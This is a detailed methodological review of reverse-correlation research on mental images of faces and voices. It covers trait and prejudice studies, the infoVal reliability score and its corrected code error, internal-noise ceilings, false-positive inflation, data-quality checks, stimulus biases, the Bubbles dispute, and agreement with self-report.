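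Researchers could easily have guessed that a smile looks trustworthy, but not that the dominant face would have a sharp outline. *Visualising mental representations* argues that researchers working with photographs or computer-generated faces would probably have missed it.

Another technique gives partly independent evidence that these regions matter. Robinson, Blais and colleagues (2014), in *The dual nature of the human face*, had 50 people rate 300 computer-generated faces for each trait, first through small randomly placed windows and then in full. Comparing the two ratings showed how seeing each region changed the judgement. Faces seemed more trustworthy when the eyes and mouth were visible, and more dominant when the area around the eyes and eyebrows was visible. Seeing the mouth or the left side of the jaw made faces seem less dominant.

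The importance of the eyes and mouth therefore does not depend on one base face or one kind of noise. But because the windows leave each feature's shape unchanged, they show only where the useful information is, not whether people associate trust with an upturned mouth in particular.

### Prejudice and the Moroccan face

The Dutch observers in the Moroccan-face studies only had to pick the more Moroccan-looking image, not judge character from a face as observers in the trait experiments did. *Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind* (Dotsch, Wigboldus and colleagues, 2008) tested whether more prejudiced people would still produce more negative-looking faces.

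A separate reaction-time test measured participants' prejudice. Participants sorted Moroccan names, positive words and negative words using two keys. Those who were slower when the names shared a key with the positive words counted as more prejudiced. Independent raters then judged how criminal the classification images looked. In the first study, the images from highly prejudiced participants looked more criminal as a group. The second study used more trials to sharpen each person's image and found the same relation among individuals.

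Dotsch and colleagues collected reaction-time scores, choices between noisy faces, and strangers' ratings of the resulting images. They conclude that prejudice changes how people picture members of the group. The Association for Psychological Science's *Prejudice Affects Perception of Ethnic Minority Faces* also quotes them suggesting that this may help to maintain the stereotype, because a prejudiced person may more readily recognise a criminal-looking Moroccan as Moroccan. Consistent with this suggestion, a 2011 follow-up found that people with more negative associations were more likely to classify criminal-looking faces as Moroccan.

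The raters may have held the stereotype too, so an image might have looked criminal to them partly because it looked Moroccan. The prejudiced observers might simply have produced more strongly Moroccan-looking faces. A correlation also can't establish that the prejudice came first.

*Visualising mental representations* reviews later experiments that deal with both problems by using groups with no existing stereotype. In one, participants read that members of an invented "Group X" had behaved well or badly, and saw noisy faces alongside the descriptions. They then chose which of two faces looked more like a typical member. Those who had read about good behaviour produced images that raters found more trustworthy and less criminal. Both conditions had shown the same noisy faces with the descriptions, so the information about behaviour was enough to change the imagined face.

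Even an arbitrary group label can affect how people picture faces. Ratner and colleagues told participants, at random, that they tended to overestimate or underestimate the number of dots on a screen. Participants then picked out faces that looked like "over-estimators" or "under-estimators". Raters generally judged the images of a participant's own group more favourably than those of the other group. Researchers would be unlikely to ask in a questionnaire what an over-estimator looks like, and few respondents would have an answer.

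Some of the biases are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. When German and Portuguese participants picked out European-looking faces, each group's image looked more like its own nationality. In a second study, other German and Portuguese participants picked out Australian-looking faces, and the two groups' images did not differ. A classification image can therefore reveal an association without showing whether the person approves of it, or even knows of it.

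### When the question asks for an evaluation

An image of the letter S or of Mary can be checked for accuracy against its subject, but there is no comparable standard for a trustworthy face. Sutherland and Young (2022) note that impressions of character from faces have at best limited accuracy, so Dotsch and Todorov's image is a poor guide to which people deserve trust. It summarises how observers use facial features to judge whether a stranger is trustworthy, which is a judgement of worth.

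The resulting image also depends on the wording of the question. A person has no single template for a good face that every question would recover. Observers judging dominance and observers judging trustworthiness saw variations of the same base face but gave weight to different parts of it. Asking them which man they would hire or lend money to might have produced different images again.

Two questions can also lead to nearly the same template. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil and colleagues (2021) played 20 French speakers 880 pairs of invented words with random changes in pitch, loudness and duration. In two sessions a week apart, the listeners chose the voice that sounded more dishonest in one and more certain in the other. The two judgements shared a pattern of sound. A researcher who had asked only about honesty might have taken this pattern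 for the sound of honesty, when the listeners could have been responding to how certain the speaker seemed.

Both questions asked listeners to judge the speaker directly. In daily life, people more often decide whether to believe a claim or follow an instruction, and their impression of the speaker is only one influence on that decision. Ponsot and colleagues leave open whether listeners use the same pitch contours when a trait matters to a judgement but they haven't been asked to judge it.

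## How reliable are the recovered images?

Even random key presses produce an image, so researchers need evidence that an image reflects a stable pattern in the observer's responses. If they compare two groups, they also need evidence that the difference would reappear with new members of each group.

### How infoVal works

Brinkman and colleagues based infoVal on the length of the average noise pattern (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Consistent choices reinforce one another and make the average longer, while random ones mostly cancel.

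Even random picks don't cancel completely, so the researcher has to find out how long a random average usually is:

1. Average the noise patterns of the images the observer chose, before any rescaling, and compute the length of the result.
2. Simulate a person who picks at random on every trial of the same task, with the same stimuli, and compute that length too. Repeat this 10,000 times.
3. Find the median of the simulated lengths, and then their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of a simulated length from that median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 turns it into an estimate of the standard deviation, if the simulated lengths roughly follow a bell curve.
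4. Compute the score:

infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / (1.4826 × MAD)

A score of 2 means that the observer's average is two standard deviations longer than a typical random one. The simulated person has to complete as many trials as the real one, because random averages get shorter as trials accumulate. An average of 300 random picks is about 1.8 times as long as an average of 1,000, so comparing a careless participant's 300 trials with 1,000 simulated ones could make the participant look highly informative.

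A low score can have several causes. The person may have pressed keys carelessly or followed a rule that averaging cannot recover, like the observer who accepted an edge whichever side was lighter. Brinkman and colleagues add that some people may have no clear picture of the category. They also suggest that researchers can drop everyone who scores below 1.96. In a study of how Dutch people picture Moroccans, that cutoff could remove careful participants who have no particular face in mind, which would make the stereotype look more widespread than it is.

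### The test with 151 people

Brinkman and colleagues tried the score on 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online. Each participant completed 1,000 trials in an average of 34 minutes, choosing either the more male or the more female of two noisy faces. Three to five days later, 67 of the online participants repeated the task.

People with higher infoVal scores produced more similar images in the two sessions, and infoVal explained 63% of the variation between people in how well their two images matched. A sample in which nobody's images matched well could produce the same 63%, so this figure is not the retest correlation. Images with higher scores also looked more clearly male or female to raters and were easier to sort into male and female by their pixels alone.

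Some of the link between infoVal and retest reliability is built in, because people who respond consistently get an average noise pattern with a larger magnitude and also tend to reproduce it. The link is still useful because infoVal needs only one session. However, the retest sample was favourable, since Brinkman and colleagues invited people back only if at least two-thirds of their first-session responses had taken longer than 300 milliseconds.

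In the laboratory, 68% of participants scored above 1.96, compared with 54% online. Yet the group images from the two samples closely resembled each other, with pixel correlations of 0.84 for the male face and 0.87 for the female face. Averaging over 29 to 46 people produced a recognisable face even though many individual images were indistinguishable from those produced by random responding.

### The miscalculated scores

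A few months later, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, pointed out that the code behind these results did not match the published formula. The code measured length by adding up the absolute pixel values instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This made little difference, because the two measures correlated at 0.995. The code also left out the constant 1.4826, which made every score about 48% too high.

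Schmitz and colleagues then repeated the original simulation with and without the errors. Each simulated observer sees 1,000 pairs of noise patterns and picks the brighter one, except on a fixed share of trials, when it picks at random. The table shows the share of simulated observers that scored above 1.96.

| Trials answered at random | Above 1.96, with the errors | Above 1.96, corrected |
|---|---|---|
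| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 55.3% | 30.2% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The bottom row gives the false-positive rate. Only unusually long averages count as evidence against random responding, so a score that behaved exactly like a z-score would exceed 1.96 about 2.5% of the time. Brinkman and colleagues had found 4.8% in their own run and took it as a good match to the conventional 5%, but the match was a coincidence caused by the missing constant. The corrected score is stricter than it needs to be, so it misses more observers who have some real signal.

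Much of the original study still holds. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the link with retesting and the advantage of the laboratory sample should be almost unaffected. Brinkman and colleagues also compared their participants' scores with the simulated ones and concluded that most people had responded as if at random on 50% to 75% of trials. Both sets of scores contained the same errors, so this estimate also holds if a simulated observer judging brightness adequately represents a person judging faces.

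The shares of participants scoring above 1.96, given as 68% and 54%, are too high. A published score of 1.96 corresponds to about 1.3 on the corrected scale, and a participant needed a published score of about 2.9 to reach 1.96 on that scale. The average score drops from 3.9 to about 2.6 in the laboratory and from 2.9 to about 2.0 online, which puts the online average roughly at the threshold.

Schmitz submitted a correction to rcicr, the software package that many of these studies use, and its maintainer, Dotsch, accepted it. The current manual, Dotsch (2026), *Reverse-Correlation Image-Classification Toolbox*, recommends at least 10,000 simulated responders and describes how to repeat the simulation with new random choices to see how much a score depends on chance. The release notes for rcicrdiagnostics, a separate package for checking data, still give the uncorrected average from the 2019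 study, 3 to 4, as the benchmark.

According to those release notes, an earlier version of the package failed any dataset in which fewer than half the participants scored above 1.96. The developer dropped this rule because scores depend heavily on the task and the category, so the rule failed many studies whose participants had followed the instructions.

### Repeating the task

If an observer's template hasn't changed when they are retested with new noise patterns, the two recovered images share their true part and have independent errors. In the linear model, the expected correlation between the images is then q / (1 + q), which is also the squared correlation of either image with the template. A retest correlation of 0.4 would therefore mean that each image correlates at about 0.63 with the template.

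This no longer works if the researcher reuses the old patterns. An observer with no internal noise would repeat every answer and produce an identical image, even after only ten trials, when the image is almost entirely sampling error. More generally, if the observer repeats their answer on a share *a* of the trials, the errors in the two images have a correlation of 2*a* − 1. Brinkman and colleagues used the same stimulus materials for both samples. If they also reused those materials in the second session, part of the similarity between sessions comes from shared error.

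Either kind of retest requires many trials. In *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, six people each completed 4,000 trials with stark black-and-white pictures of faces, over two sessions about three days apart. That left only 250 trials per session for each of the eight base images.

### Showing the same stimuli twice

Reusing stimuli is the right choice for measuring internal noise. In a *double-pass* test, the observer judges the same set of stimuli twice. The external noise is identical both times, so any change in an answer must come from the observer.

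The amount of disagreement can be converted into an amount of internal noise. Recall that ρ² is the share of the variance in the decision variable that comes from external noise. On two showings of the same stimulus, the external part is the same and the internal part is new, so the two decision variables have a correlation of ρ². Two bell-shaped variables with correlation r fall on the same side of their averages with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For an unbiased observer, this gives

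share of repeated answers = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ²)/π

The same rule gives a ceiling on prediction. The best possible model would know the template exactly and compute T·n without error, but it still could not know the internal noise on a given trial. Its prediction has a correlation of ρ with the observer's decision variable, so

highest possible accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Internal noise relative to external noise | ρ² | Same answer on both showings | Best possible prediction |
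|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Half as large | 0.8 | 80% | 85% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| Twice as large | 0.2 | 56% | 65% |

Perception experiments often find that internal noise has about the same standard deviation as external noise. At that level, observers change their answers on a third of repeated trials, and even a perfect model of the template would mispredict their answers on a quarter of them.

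The model's prediction can be more accurate than the observer's own repetition because internal noise affects both of the observer's answers but not the prediction.

We can also bound the ceiling without assuming bell curves. Suppose an observer says "yes" to a particular stimulus with probability p, and let d be the distance between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so d = |2p − 1|. The best guess about that stimulus is right with probability (1 + d)/2, and two showings draw the same answer with probability (1 + d²)/2. Because d lies between 0 and 1, its average over all stimuli is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. If *a* is again the share of repeated answers, the ceiling must therefore lie between *a* and

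(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

With 67% agreement, the ceiling is somewhere between 67% and 79%, whatever the shape of the noise.

In face tasks, people are estimated to respond as if at random on 50% to 75% of trials. If they followed their template perfectly on the rest, they would give the same answer on roughly 53% to 63% of trials when shown them again. Someone who knew the template exactly would predict only about 63% to 75% of their choices. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to reject a model of the observer, or a reward model that has to predict labellers' choices.

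The ceiling is most useful for deciding whether a model is missing something. If a classification image predicts 74% of new responses and the ceiling is 75%, the linear template predicts nearly as well as any model could. If it predicts only 60%, the observer's responses depend on the stimuli in some systematic way that the image doesn't capture. The image may contain too much sampling error, or the observer may be responding to combinations of features. Researchers have to make the comparison on trials they did not use to compute the image, since an image always fits its own trials too well.

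Agreement between a person's answers to repeated trials can be high for reasons unrelated to the concept being studied. A person who presses the left key 80% of the time without looking will repeat 68% of their answers by chance, slightly more than an unbiased, attentive observer with equal internal and external noise would. Remembering a distinctive stimulus from the first showing also raises agreement. An observer who always picks the darker face, whatever the question, would also show high agreement.

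Internal noise may vary even within one person. *Alpha-Band Phase Modulates Perceptual Sensitivity by Changing Internal Noise and Sensory Tuning* reports an experiment in which six observers each completed 6,020 trials, looking for faint striped targets in noise while researchers recorded their brains' electrical activity. The observers responded more consistently to identical stimuli when these arrived at a favourable point in the alpha rhythm, a regular fluctuation in that activity. A double-pass test measures internal noise averaged over all such fluctuations.

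### When new raters judge group averages

Many studies in social psychology compare groups rather than individuals, by having new raters judge one averaged image per group.

The usual statistical test checks whether the ratings of the two group images differ by more than disagreement among the raters could explain. It treats the two images as fixed, so it does not account for how different they would have looked if other people had produced them. Any two group averages differ a little by chance. If raters can see this difference at all, enough raters will make it statistically significant.

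Suppose the two groups have the same template, and 50 people in each produce an image. If each image were rated for trustworthiness, the scores would have a standard deviation of half a point. Assuming that an averaged image gets the average score of the images in it, the chance difference between the two group images has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Now suppose 100 raters judge both group images, and the differences they report have a standard deviation of one point. The test uses a standard error of 0.1, which covers only the raters' disagreement. The true standard error is 0.14, so the test gives a "significant" result about 17% of the time instead of 5%. With 400 raters, this rises to 38%.

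Recruiting more raters makes false positives more common here, even though it normally improves a study. Recruiting more people to produce the images helps, but less so if the researcher stretches each group image to full contrast, because stretching also magnifies chance differences.

Cone and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure*, brought this problem to the field's attention. One of them was Dotsch, whose own work did much to make the method popular. According to Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have inflated false-positive rates. Many of these studies may have detected real effects with a test that was too lenient, so the estimate doesn't mean that two-thirds of the findings are false. Schmitz and colleagues think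 it very likely that the field has a replication problem, but as of 2024 they knew of no reports of one.

The second of the two studies of how Dutch people picture Moroccans is the better evidence because it used individual images rather than group images.

Researchers have since dealt with the problem in different ways. *The Neglected C of Intercultural Relations*, a set of three studies on how people living abroad picture the locals, kept the group images but also checked whether the pixel correlations between them matched both the predictions and the ratings. They matched in two of the studies and less clearly in the third, but they matched overall when the researchers combined all three. Chance differences between the images would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but a correlation between two group images also depends on who happened to produce them.

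*How do people perceive listeners?* likewise used one image of a good listener and one of a bad listener, on the grounds that effects found with group images have often reappeared with subgroup images. Researchers make subgroup images by dividing each group into smaller sets of people and averaging within each set, which gives several images per group and some measure of how much they vary. Past agreement between the two kinds of image is reassuring about the method in general, but it can't show that the difference found in this study was real. The study had 385 raters, and its calculation of the smallest detectable effect took only the raters into account.

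The full remedy is to have raters judge every participant's own image. The analysis can then treat both the raters and the people who produced the images as samples from larger populations, and a difference counts only if it is large compared with the variation among both groups. *De-gendering and dehumanization in mental representations*, which studied how people picture autistic men and women, did this with 527 individual images and 573 raters. It includes the group-average images only as illustrations.

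Individual images are much noisier than group images. If 50 people complete 500 trials each, the group image is based on 25,000 responses and each individual image on 500. In *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults*, no pixel in any individual image reached statistical significance. The researchers therefore averaged the images by age group, after checking how well each one correlated with its group's average. In one condition, the mean correlation was 0.33, and 30 of the 31 correlations were positive. In another, the mean was 0.22.

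Even these figures overstate how much people agree. Each image is part of the average it is compared with, so 31 images of pure noise would each have a correlation of about 0.18 with their own average. The correlations also covered only the 297 pixels where at least one group image was significant, which would tend to raise them further. Some agreement probably remains after allowing for both effects.

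Using individual images therefore avoids some false positives but misses some real effects, unless researchers collect more trials or use one of the newer designs that get more information from each response. Researchers can also leave out the raters and test directly whether the individual images of two groups differ at particular pixels. rcisignal, a software package for analysing these experiments, offers several such tests. Its guide warns that some of them come from brain imaging and that nobody has yet validated those on classification images of faces. Pixel tests also can't replace raters entirely, because a reliable difference around the mouth doesn't show whether the face looks friendlier.

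### Inattentive participants and mishandled data

Hundreds of nearly identical choices are tedious, and some participants stop trying. In Brinkman and colleagues' data, people whose median response time was under 750 milliseconds tended to have low infoVal scores. Participants who still scored below 1.96 after 500 trials did not improve over the next 500, as we would expect if they had given up, while those above it kept improving.

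Kevane and Koopmann-Holm (2021), in *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces*, developed checks for this kind of problem and applied them to 12 studies. The studies used five base faces, with participants from Burkina Faso, China, the Netherlands, the United States and an international sample. The checks test for order effects, which are changes in how people respond as the task goes on, for instance because someone starts answering at random partway through. They also test for runs, in which someone presses the same key many times in a row.

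Because the noise is random, even a careful observer should find the better image on the left about half the time, so the left and right presses should look much like a series of coin tosses. The chance of getting 20 or more identical results in a row in 500 tosses is roughly 1 in 2,000, so a participant with several runs of that length was almost certainly not looking at the faces.

Participants who always press the same key can distort the group image more than those who press keys at random. Random pressers each produce a different meaningless image, and averaging makes these fade. But participants often all see the same noise patterns on the same sides of the screen. Everyone who always presses "left" then produces the same meaningless image, and averaging does not make it fade, however many of them there are.

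Kevane and Koopmann-Holm also flag pairs of images that contrast too little, where even an attentive observer has to guess. For each study, they compared two sets of individual images, one from likely compliers and clearly contrasting pairs, the other from likely non-compliers and poorly contrasting pairs. Removing bad trials in this way can make an image cleaner, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a good image, because the remaining trials may still be too few or too inconsistent.

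Errors in handling the data can be harder to notice than careless participants. The rcicrdiagnostics tutorial describes several that produce a plausible picture without any error message. For example, if the stimulus numbers are off by one, the software matches every response with the noise from a neighbouring trial. The resulting image is meaningless, but it still looks like a face because it includes the base face. infoVal would usually reveal this mistake, because the responses are unrelated to the noise they are matched with.

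InfoVal cannot detect swapped response codes. If the experiment's software records each chosen image as the rejected one, a study of trustworthy faces will produce an untrustworthy face. Computing infoVal again with all the responses reversed, as the tutorial proposes, does not reveal the error. In a two-image task, reversing every response turns the average noise pattern into its negative, which has the same length, so the two scores are always equal. To find the error, the researcher has to look at the image or include a category such as "happy", for which everyone knows roughly what the face should look like.

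## What distorts the image, and does it show the concept?

A study with swapped response codes can pass every reliability check. Its untrustworthy face, mislabelled as trustworthy, would reappear on retesting and become clearer with more trials. More trials reduce random error, which comes from chance patterns in the noise, but not bias, which is any difference between the image and the template that would remain after unlimited trials. Retesting can't reveal a bias that both images contain.

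### What the stimuli leave out

A feature may be missing from a classification image because observers ignored it or because the stimuli never varied it. Fine detail is often missing because the noise cannot represent it. The smallest sine-wave gratings in common use repeat 32 times across the image. In a picture 512 pixels wide, each dark band is eight pixels across, so a thin wrinkle can appear only as a smudge. The study of how younger and older people picture ageing added a sixth, finer layer of noise, which raised the number of random contrasts from 4,092 to 16,380. The noise can also vary colour, but according to *Visualising mental representations*, each added colour dimension increases the number of stimuli needed.

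The base face involves a similar trade-off. In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022) write that it cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred. Some of that reduction probably comes from the sine-wave noise usually used with it. Jack, Caldara and Schyns (2012) laid white noise over a base face to compare how Western and East Asian observers picture emotions, and they still used 12,000 trials per person.

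The final image resembles the base face, most obviously in age, hairstyle and pose, and raters respond to these features as well as to whatever the observer contributed. Comparing two groups' images removes much of this effect if both were made from the same base face.

The comparison does not remove a less obvious effect of the base face. Suppose an observer finds a face most trustworthy when the upward curve of its mouth is exactly 2 on some scale, and less trustworthy the further the curve is from 2. If the base face is at 0, the observer picks the more upturned mouths, and the average noise contains a smile. If it is at 4, the observer picks the less upturned mouths, and the average contains a frown. If it is at 2, a noise pattern and its negative move the mouth equally far from the ideal, so the observer has no preference and the average contains nothing at the mouth.

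The observer's concept is the same in all three cases. The average noise shows how this person would alter this particular face, rather than the face they have in mind. Adding the noise back to the base face helps only partly, because the researcher chooses how much to scale the noise, and the calculation doesn't ensure that the resulting smile is at 2.

This helps explain why noise-based studies have recovered images of particular people only when the base image already resembled them. Roop and colleagues warn more generally that current techniques for making reverse correlation more efficient also bias its results.

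### Features that vary together

Photographs and recordings would avoid the artificial look of noisy faces, but their features tend to occur together. As the two-pixel example showed, a feature that observers ignore can get weight because it is correlated with one they use. The usual remedy, multiplying by the inverse covariance, is reliable only for Gaussian stimuli.

*Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization of human perceptual templates* (2025) tests five possible corrections on people. Researchers had tried many such methods on single nerve cells, but never on human observers. The experimental conditions varied in how closely people's behaviour resembled simple template matching. Logistic regression and the search for the most informative direction in stimulus space did best, but the study also identified plausible situations in which both give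 misleading results.

Logistic regression can give weight to a feature that the observer ignores. Suppose a set of photographs contains downturned mouths, level mouths and broad smiles, and teeth are visible only in the smiles. An observer ignores teeth, distrusts the downturned mouths, and trusts the level mouths and the smiles equally, so that the log-odds of answering "trustworthy" are −1, 1 and 1. If the researcher codes the three mouths as −1, 0 and 1, a regression with one weight for the mouth and one for teeth fits these responses perfectly by giving the mouth a weight of +2 and teeth a weight of −2.

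The researcher would conclude that this observer dislikes visible teeth, and more photographs of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The regression fits trust as rising in a straight line as the mouth turns up. Because trust doesn't rise that way, the error in the fit shows up as a negative weight on teeth. Stimuli that combined every mouth shape with and without teeth would bring that weight to zero, but some of them would look odd. Natural stimuli make the task more realistic, but the results then depend more on the model of the observer.

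### Answers from people who have no view

The two-image task does not let observers answer that neither face fits. If an observer with no mental picture of the category picks at random, they add only random error, which averages out across a group. But if they choose for some other reason, such as picking the more pleasant face whenever they are unsure, their responses are consistent, their infoVal is high, and their image looks as meaningful as anyone else's.

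In the experiment with "over-estimators" and "under-estimators" of dots, participants probably just chose nicer faces for their own group. Their choices are evidence of favouritism, but not of a stored picture of over-estimators.

The same doubt applies to the images researchers have published of everyday categories, including bankers, financial advisors, nursery teachers and power-lifters. A participant with no particular face in mind for a financial advisor could still choose whichever face looks richer.

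Researchers can check whether people used some other concepts in place of the intended one by having the same people produce images of several categories. Imhoff and Dotsch had German participants produce images of themselves, a German and a European. *Visualising mental representations* reports that the self-image and the German image each explained a separate part of the variation in the European image. Participants seem to have relied on the faces they knew best when asked for a European.

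### Averages that match nobody

A group image represents its members accurately only if they share a template. If half of a group judges trustworthiness only by the brow and the other half only by the mouth, the group image gives equal weight to both, a combination that no member uses. If half the group instead trusts a heavy brow and the other half distrusts it, the brow disappears from the image even though everyone relies on it.

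Splitting the participants into random halves would not reveal the problem, because each half would contain the same mixture and produce the same misleading image. Adding more participants would only make that image smoother.

This matters more for some judgements than for others. Albohn and colleagues had 99 people rate 120 photographs of neutral faces for masculinity, femininity or trustworthiness, and measured how much of the variation in ratings came from shared judgements of the faces and how much from differences between people. Shared judgements accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in ratings of masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% for trustworthiness. Personal differences accounted for less than 20% for masculinity and femininity, and between 20% and 65% for trustworthiness. The higher figure includes some people's tendency to rate all faces higher or lower than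 others did.

An averaged male face is therefore likely to resemble what most of the group had in mind, while an averaged trustworthy face may not. The 4% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because the photographs all had neutral expressions and people might agree more about smiles. Still, someone whose image of a dominant face differs from everyone else's may have an unusual idea of dominance, which studies that report only group images would hide or treat as an outlier.

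### A stored picture or a way of doing the task?

Even an unbiased estimate of the template might not show a concept. The template is the set of weights that best explains a person's responses in one task, and those weights could come from a picture in memory, the features that happen to separate the two possible answers, or a shortcut that makes the task easier.

Social psychologists have mostly read classification images in one of two ways, as the features people use to tell categories apart or as evidence of how attitudes distort a mental picture. In *Visualising mental representations*, Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch try to unite the two by proposing that the images reflect internal representations that determine how people perceive others. They base this on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and revises the prediction when it is wrong. When the input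 is unclear, as with a couch in a dark living room, the prediction has more influence on what a person sees. A person's template for trustworthiness would guide both their choices between noisy faces and what they see in a stranger's face.

In support, Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch cite the studies of prejudice against Moroccans and the experiment with the invented Group X, in which the images also correlated with separate measures of bias against the group. They acknowledge that nobody had formally tested the proposal. A simpler account fits these findings equally well. A dislike of Moroccans could influence choices between faces, reactions to names and the sorting of photographs without a mental picture causing any of them. The reaction-time test used only names and words, so it is not clear why a mental picture of a face should determine the result. To separate the accounts, an experimenter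 would have to change the mental picture without changing the attitude, then test whether perception changed.

A much simpler judgement provides stronger evidence that an image can reflect a strategy. Gold, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2000) showed people four discs, each with a wedge cut out, at the corners of an imaginary square. When the wedges face inwards, people see a square whose sides seem to continue across the gaps. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and observers had to say which. In a second condition, all the wedges faced the same way, so nobody saw a square, but the discs were still rotated and observers still sorted the patterns into two kinds.

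All four discs carried useful information in both conditions. With the illusory square, observers relied on one or two of its vertical sides, including the empty gaps between the discs, but without it they relied on the edges of a single disc. That disc was enough to answer the question, so they ignored the others, though they surely still thought of the pattern as having four. Likewise, a classification image of a trustworthy face that contains only a mouth and eyebrows could show the parts that observers found convenient to check.

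### The dispute over Bubbles

If people adapt their strategy to the task, the stimuli may change what the experimenter wants to measure. This was at issue in a dispute over Bubbles, a relative of reverse correlation that Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001. Bubbles covers the stimulus instead of adding noise to it, leaving only small, randomly placed windows. The analysis then finds where a window made correct answers more likely. Robinson and colleagues used the same idea for the windowed faces in their study of trustworthiness and dominance.

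Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, raised a theoretical objection and a practical one. They proved that for a linear observer telling two patterns apart, the Bubbles result is approximately

a constant + blurred (T × D)

where T is the template and D is the difference between the two patterns, multiplied pixel by pixel. The windows blur the product twice. Wherever the two patterns are identical, D is zero and the template is lost. A researcher who has a classification image can calculate what Bubbles would have found, but can't do the reverse.

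To examine the practical objection, they repeated the fat-or-thin task with three students, who saw the patterns through about 30 windows at a time. In the condition without an illusory square, all three relied on two or three discs, whereas all eight people tested with reverse correlation had used only one. The likely reason is that the windows show different discs on different trials, so an observer has to use whichever one is visible. With the illusory square, one student used a single disc, which no one tested with reverse correlation had done in that condition. The gaps between the discs could not appear in any of the results, because a window onto an empty region does not change the image.

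Gosselin and Schyns replied that the linear model is too limited to set standards for research on visual categories. They also argued that windows one pixel wide would avoid the blurring, and that dividing by D would then recover the template. In face identification experiments they reported, people seemed to use similar strategies with both methods. They added that objects in daily life are often partly hidden anyway.

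In their *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Murray and Gold granted that the linear model is only a first approximation, but argued that dividing by D fails where D is zero and greatly magnifies error where it is nearly zero. People do use such places. For example, people use fixed landmarks when judging alignment and respond to noise just before and after a stimulus appears. One of the new face experiments had also used 400 to 700 tiny windows instead of the usual 25 or so, which gives people much less reason to switch strategy. Finally, showing that Bubbles leaves strategy unchanged in one task does not refute evidence that it changes strategy in another, and Gosselin and Schyns had not discussed the experiment with the discs.

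Murray and Gold are right on that last point, since they claimed only that the method can disrupt strategies. How often it does so with faces is a separate question. In *When less is more*, Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) measured people's ability to process whole faces and counted how many windows each person needed. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.72 after allowing for general visual and cognitive ability. People who were better with whole faces thus tended to be better with fragments too, so Bubbles probably doesn't call on a wholly different skill. But the correlation doesn't show that people use the same features in both cases. Someone who can recognise a face from any of several features would do well at both, even if they normally used only one.

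Heavy noise in ordinary reverse correlation might also change what people do, though Murray and Gold think this unlikely. In practically every task researchers have checked, the contrast energy people need (a measure based on the square of the contrast) rises roughly linearly with the noise's power, as we would expect if they used one strategy throughout. But this threshold can be measured only in tasks with correct answers, so the evidence can't settle whether someone judging trustworthiness in a noisy picture uses the same features as they would on meeting a person.

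### Faces with a known original

Memory tasks allow a more direct check, since the experimenter knows what the observer is trying to recall. In *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, Ueda (2025) had participants memorise a face and then repeatedly choose which of two noisy faces looked more like it. A face recognition program compared the resulting images with the original. The similarity levelled off after about 200 trials. The images contained some features of the memorised face, but results varied considerably between people and between faces. Even with group images, the program could not always identify which of two faces a group had memorised.

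A bias that more trials do not remove would produce this levelling off, but so would a poor memory of the face. The program may also contribute, because such software is built for photographs rather than blurry composites.

Even when researchers know what the original looked like, they can't always tell where a distortion arose. Karremans, Dotsch and Corneille (2011) had women memorise a man's face and then do the same kind of task. The single women's images of him looked more attractive than those made by women in relationships. The researchers suggested that the women in relationships either had not taken in how attractive he was or had lost that information when recalling him. A third possibility is that all the women remembered him equally well, but the single women tended to choose the more attractive face when two noisy versions looked equally like him.

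### Comparing the images with what people say

Social groups have no original to compare the image with, but researchers can at least ask people directly. Researchers often use reverse correlation because people may be unwilling or unable to report their views. Yet only 13% of the papers that Axt, Siemers and colleagues (2023) examined in *The Mind's "Aye"?* included a matching self-report question.

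Axt and colleagues asked the direct questions that earlier studies had left out. They searched for studies in which people pictured real social groups and new raters judged the images, and found 23 papers containing 32 usable studies. They turned each of the 148 analyses into a question. In one original study, for example, raters thought the image of a welfare recipient looked more incompetent than the image of a non-recipient. Axt and colleagues instead asked people how competent welfare recipients and non-recipients are. In all, 3,441 people answered online.

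Self-report led to the same conclusion in 82 of the 148 analyses, or 55%. If each study counts equally, the figure is 59%. Agreement was no better when reverse correlation had found no effect, since self-report also found none in only nine of those 21 analyses. Small samples are unlikely to explain the mismatches, because most of the new tests had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, although the original effects may have been inflated.

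The sizes of the effects in reverse correlation were unrelated to those in self-report (correlation −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.10), so the size of the difference between two images did not predict how large a difference people would report. This doesn't mean that the two methods usually found effects in opposite directions. The median effect was larger in reverse correlation (0.39, against 0.24 for self-report).

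Axt and colleagues then looked for what predicted whether reverse correlation and self-report agreed. New participants rated how offensive each finding would be to admit, how easy the groups were to imagine, and how surprising the finding was. The methods disagreed more often on findings that were more offensive to admit, as we would expect if people hold back when asked directly. But those findings also tended to be more surprising, and when the analysis included all three ratings, only surprise still predicted agreement. Self-report reproduced the unsurprising findings. This result weakens the case that reverse correlation gets past people's reluctance, but it explains little by itself, because people are unsurprised by a finding they would have reported themselves.

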